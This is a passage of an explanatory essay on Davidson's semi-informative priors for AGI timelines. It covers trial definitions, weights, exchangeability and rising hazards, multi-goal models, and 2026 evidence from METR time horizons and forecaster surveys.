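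Under this definition, a field whose total research grows faster gets more trials a year. Each 1% increase is a trial, so growth of 4.3% a year gives about four trials and growth of 11% gives ten or eleven. Davidson treats 4.3%, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014, as normal. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year for two decades.

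At that rate each year contains about 2.5 times the normal number of trials. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 normal years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. Putting these into the earlier formula gives

1 − 458/498 = 8%.

Faster growth raises the forecast even though it also adds failures. The number of future trials increases 2.5 times, while the denominator increases much less because most of it comes from the first-trial probability of 1/300.

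The growth figures are uncertain. Davidson's sources suggested that AI research was growing by anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the forecast between 3.2% and 11%. If normal growth were 8.6%, the central forecast would be 5.1%.

### Counting computing power

The third trial definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. It comes from the same growth model, with computation in place of researcher-years. Computation had been growing much faster than the number of researchers, because it was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. As of September 2020, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used the most computation, about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and had cost around $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He considered both $100 million and $100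 billion for the cost of the most expensive training run by then, and averaged the results.

Davidson had no obvious way to choose the first-trial probability for such a trial, so he tried four approaches. One compares computation with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation, which gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

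The other three approaches use biology:

- The lifetime approach gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, or about 10²⁴ operations. The result is 12%.
- The evolutionary approach gives an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate for all the nervous systems in the course of evolution. It counts failures only from 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks while looking for bugs. The result is 18%.
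- The last approach spreads an 80% probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, and reserves 20% for larger amounts. It does without a beta prior altogether, and the result is 22%.

The average of the four is about 15%. Davidson does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, and he admits that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, because the person in isolation was not supposed to use estimates of how much computation AGI requires. So the highest of the three central results (4% for years, 8% for research and 15% for computation) rests on the most speculative reasoning.

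### Combining the forecasts

Davidson gives each set of inputs, or update rule, an initial weight and then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. He uses the example of a button to explain why the weights have to change. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button works, in which case each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and a 50% chance that it never makes one. If Alex never changes these weights, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so there is a 58% chance of hearing at least one in the first three presses. But Alex also gives a 50% probability to never hearing anything, and these probabilities add up to more than 100%. To be consistent, Alex must lower the weight on the working button after each silent press, from 1/2 to 1/3 after the first.

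The same thing happens with AGI. In 1956 the central calendar-year rule would have given an 82% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and the researcher-year rule would have given 65%. If the two rules start with equal weights, the absence of AGI by that date moves the calendar-year rule to about 56% and the researcher-year rule to about 44%. The evolutionary rule loses very little weight, because it counts failures only from a recent date.

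One of the options is that AGI is impossible, which a beta prior alone would rule out. Davidson initially gives this option a 10% probability in his central forecast. He also uses it to test values of the first-trial probability. Suppose the probability that AGI is impossible starts at 20%, and the alternative is a calendar-year rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise the probability of impossibility only to 23%. With 1/10, they raise it to 67%, which he finds implausible. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

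His final forecasts are:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start later than 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Calendar years as trials (starting weight) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Research as trials (starting weight) | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Computation as trials (starting weight) | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| "Impossible" (starting weight) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
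| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. He considers the low and high forecasts reasonable bounds, though they are fairly extreme because each combines pessimistic or optimistic assumptions about several inputs.

The central forecast rises by eight percentage points between 2020 and 2036, but by only twelve between 2036 and 2100. This is partly because Davidson assumes slower growth after 2036, with the number of researchers rising by about 4% a year and spending on the largest training run staying flat. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) estimates that the probability of AGI having arrived reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% some time after 2100.

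All these figures include some probability of AGI arriving between 2021 and 2025. Some readers in 2021 thought the state of the technology already ruled that out. Davidson suggested they count those five years as failures too, which lowers the central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

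## Are years of AI research interchangeable trials?

With calendar years as trials, Davidson's model treats 1957 and 2026 as two tosses of the same coin. We can't check this against the record of failures, because the record looks the same in every order. But infinite exchangeability implies that the hazard can only fall or stay level as failures accumulate, and you can compare that with what you believe about research.

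### Why the hazard cannot rise

Write Fₙ for the probability that the first *n* trials all fail. By de Finetti's theorem, this is an average over the possible chances of success *t*:

Fₙ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)ⁿ dμ(t).

After *n* failures, the next trial fails with probability Fₙ₊₁/Fₙ, and the hazard is one minus this ratio. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that if you multiply two quantities and average the result, the square of that average is at most the product of the averages of their squares. Apply it to the square roots of (1 − t)ⁿ and (1 − t)ⁿ⁺², whose product is (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹:

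(Fₙ₊₁)² ≤ Fₙ × Fₙ₊₂, and therefore Fₙ₊₁/Fₙ ≤ Fₙ₊₂/Fₙ₊₁.

So each failure makes the next failure at least as likely as before. The hazard stays constant only for someone who is certain of *t*.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of heads. The chance of heads on the first toss is 5.5%. After twenty tails, the coin is probably the 1% one, so the chance of heads on the next toss falls to 2.2%, although the coin has not changed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns of the same effect in measurements of AI systems. Toby Ord had concluded from success rates on tasks of different lengths that an AI agent probably becomes less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on. But some tasks are harder than others, and averaging over them also produces a falling chance of failure per minute when the chance is constant within each task.

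If you expect the hazard to rise, you do not regard the trials as infinitely exchangeable. Human survival is an example. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old man an 81/82 chance. The rule counts each year the man has survived as evidence that he will survive the next, and does not account for ageing.

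### Two ways for the hazard to rise

Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Each has a 1/20 chance of happening in any year once researchers can work on it, and no year can bring both. The hazard in year *n* is the probability that the first breakthrough has already happened, given that AGI has not arrived, multiplied by 1/20:

(n − 1)/(n + 18) × 1/20.

This probability is zero in year 1, 2.6% in year 21 and 3.8% in year 61, and it gradually approaches 5%. It rises because the longer the work goes on, the more likely it is that only one breakthrough remains.

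The chance that the next trial succeeds also rises with each failure when researchers are searching a limited list. Suppose exactly one of 100 designs works, nobody knows which, and researchers test one a year. The first test has a 1/100 chance of success. After 70 failures only 30 designs remain, so the next test has a 1/30 chance, whereas Laplace's rule would give 1/72. These trials are exchangeable, since the working design is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. But the series cannot continue past 100 trials, so it is not infinitely exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem does not apply.

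Someone who is certain that trials are exchangeable can never learn of a trend. After 50 failures followed by 50 successes, Laplace's rule gives the next trial a 1/2 chance of success, the same as if successes and failures had alternated. A forecaster can learn of a trend only if they give it some probability at the start.

Even then, a run of failures may be very weak evidence for one model over another. Suppose we compare Davidson's central calendar-year model with a two-breakthrough model in which each breakthrough has a 1/100 yearly chance. The probability of 70 failures in a row is 81% under the first model and 84% under the second, so the failures hardly favour either. Yet after those failures, the chance of success in the next year is 0.27% under the first model and 0.41% under the second. After another 50 failures, it would be 0.24% under the first and 0.55% under the second.

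### Is the chance of success constant?

The history of the light bulb contains both kinds of series. When Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, each new material perhaps had about the same chance of working as the last. But an ancient Greek inventor had no chance of making an electric light bulb, however many materials he tried. Early in the nineteenth century, inventors could make expensive, short-lived electric lights, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about forty years before Edison's. Over that longer period, the chance of success rose as materials improved and people understood electricity better. AI research since 1956 looks to me more like the longer history than the filament tests, because later researchers have methods and machines that earlier ones lacked.

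The chance of success could also fall. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. And if AGI needs three breakthroughs, each one changes the chance in later years. A model with one unknown but constant chance can't represent these changes.

A separate objection is that a single probability can hide how much is known. A coin you know to be fair and a coin you know nothing about both have a 1/2 chance of heads on the first toss. De Finetti's approach distinguishes them, because the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one under a uniform prior. But reporting only the probability for the first toss hides this difference, which can matter for decisions. Suppose preparing for AGI costs 1 and prevents a loss of 12 if AGI arrives by 2036. At Davidson's central estimate of 8%, preparing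 saves 0.96 on average, slightly less than its cost. If the right figure is his high estimate of 18%, not preparing is worse by 1.16 on average, whereas if it is his low estimate of 1%, preparing is worse by 0.88. A cautious person who wants to avoid the larger of these shortfalls will prepare.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson agrees that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He answers the objection in his report, and at greater length in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

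He first suggests starting the count in 1966, on the assumption that AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to just 4.3%. He says the later start is only a partial answer, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped from zero in 1966.

He then supposes that AGI requires several independent goals, which researchers can achieve in any order. Each goal has its own semi-informative prior. He raises the first-trial probability for each goal to keep the overall chance of AGI within a century the same, which for two goals means going from 1/300 to 1/100. After *n* years, a given goal has been achieved with probability n/(n + 99), and both have with probability [n/(n + 99)]². That is 15.4% after 64 years and 20.0% after 80, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036,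 given none by the end of 2020, is

1 − (1 − 0.200)/(1 − 0.154) = 5.4%.

His results depend on the number of goals and on the first-trial probability in the original model:

| Number of goals | Originally 1/1000 | Originally 1/300 | Originally 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

The forecast goes up because the model assigns less probability to the early years and, since the total for the century is fixed, more to later ones. With two goals, the hazard rises from 1/10,000 in the first year to about 1/289 in the 65th.

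Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can complete at most one per trial. Compared with the original model, it keeps the early chances low for longer and raises the later ones by more. With ten steps, its yearly chance overtakes the original model's after about fifty years, and from about then the two are within roughly a factor of two of each other.

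These models agree closely with the original because they assume no knowledge of how many steps remain. In the two-breakthrough example, the hazard in year 61 is 3.8%. Learning that the first breakthrough had happened would raise it to 5%, and learning that it had not would lower it to zero. Davidson calculates that if each goal starts with Laplace's even chance, knowing that two independent goals both remain unmet after 64 years of work lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. With three goals the chance is 0.8%, and with five it is 0.03%.

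Those low figures depend heavily on the assumption that the goals are independent, which Davidson calls aggressive. If researchers had already achieved 997 of 1,000 goals, the last three would still count as very hard in the model, because success with the others would not change their probabilities. Leaving the number of steps open suits the isolated person Davidson imagines, but anyone who follows AI has some evidence about which steps remain.

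### Does the shape of the distribution matter?

Davidson's last reply is that his forecast doesn't need years to resemble coin tosses. His formulas give a probability for each possible amount of time, research or computation that AGI might require, and he proposes to take this distribution as his starting assumption. He expects that any other reasonable distribution, with inputs chosen in a similar way, would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

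He has some evidence for this. If the chance stayed at 1/300 every year rather than falling after each failure, the forecast would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it would be 15% instead of 8.9%. Both changes are less than twofold, as are those in the models with several goals.

But the claim has conditions. Robin Hanson, an economist who also reviewed the report, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers dig for them. Davidson's report leaves readers to notice that he keeps the chance of AGI within a century roughly fixed. He also excludes any distribution that makes the years from 2020 to 2036 especially likely or unlikely, because nobody in 1956 could reasonably have picked them out. He admits that the argument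 is "not water-tight".

Davidson's family of distributions also fits poorly if you believe in an end-point, an amount of time or effort by which AGI will very probably exist. In his example, AGI needs at least 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and you are 90% sure it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is one trial, with one virtual success, the formula gives AGI a better than even chance by 10²³ operations. Because the distribution has such a long tail, it can reach 90% by 10⁴⁰ only by putting most of the probability near the beginning. The search through 100 designs also has an end-point, but its hazard rises as the end approaches.

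Treating the distribution as basic also weakens its theoretical justification. For infinitely exchangeable trials, de Finetti's theorem justifies using some mixture of constant chances, and a beta prior is a convenient one. Davidson concedes that without the trials, the choice of this family is "unmotivated". He has to defend it by its results, which he does by comparing it with a handful of alternatives.

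### Choosing a clock

Changing the definition of a trial moves the central forecast more than any of these changes of shape. A trial could be a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in total research. You might think that years are not interchangeable because far more people work on AI now, but that each 1% increase in total research still has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In that case, the 1% increases are the exchangeable trials.

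The yearly chance of AGI can therefore rise even if trials are exchangeable, as long as a trial is something other than a calendar year. Davidson considered counting every researcher-year as a trial. If the total number of researcher-years grows by 11% a year, then with one virtual success the yearly chance of AGI climbs towards 0.11/1.11, or 9.9%, even though the chance per researcher-year keeps falling. He rejected this definition partly because the forecast would be just as confident about the next year after a thousand years of growing effort and failure. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, which avoids this problem because each trial takes more research than the last. If the number of researchers stops growing, each trial also takes more time.

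A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* in effect proposes another clock, the number of people interested in when AI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially and you are a random draw from everyone who will ever be interested, you should expect to live near the end, with an even chance that AGI arrives within one more doubling. This gives short timelines, but only if you have good reason to treat yourself as a random draw. Time isn't obviously the right clock either, and using any clock requires judging that equal intervals on it are alike in the ways that matter.

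### Evidence since 2021

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year count will stand at 70 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then

1 − 369/379 = 2.6%,

down from 4.2%. Nearly all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. With ten years left and no extra failures, the figure would be 2.7%. The two-goal model now gives 3.4%.

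On the computation clock, each tenfold increase in the largest training run counts as about 231 trials. Davidson's figures imply roughly 4,100 trials between 1956 and GPT-3. If the largest run now uses a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3 did, that adds 694 failed trials. These failures would lower the chance of success per trial by only about 6% in his version that compares computation with research. But they would also account for nine-tenths of the trials he expected between 2020 and 2036 in his $100 million case, so updating the forecast for 2036 would require a new estimate of how fast computation will grow.

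None of these updates takes account of what AI systems can now do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

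Unlike the AGI record, tasks like these provide a series with both failures and successes. If you had checked repeatedly whether any public model could usually complete a 20-hour task, the failures would have come first and the successes last. In a series of ten checks with three successes, only one of the 120 possible orders puts all three at the end, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Better results on software tasks are good evidence that 2026 is not interchangeable with 1957, though they don't measure the yearly chance of AGI.

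Forecasters who use this sort of evidence have moved towards earlier dates. Earlier in 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By November everyone who wrote the group's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. If that estimate is right, counting only human researcher-years understates how fast research is progressing.

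Other forecasters expect a longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The panel answered before METR's November report and considered a broader milestone than the AI Futures Project's, so the dates are not directly comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that Davidson's framework generally gives later dates than models based on the details of AI progress, though the gap narrows considerably with some inputs.

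The same difficulty affects mathematics, one of Davidson's reference classes. His figure of 1/170 for the yearly chance that someone solves an open conjecture comes from the record up to 2021. If AI helps mathematicians prove conjectures faster, that figure will be too low. But if we only count years, the year such AI arrives would count as one more failure for any conjecture still unsolved.
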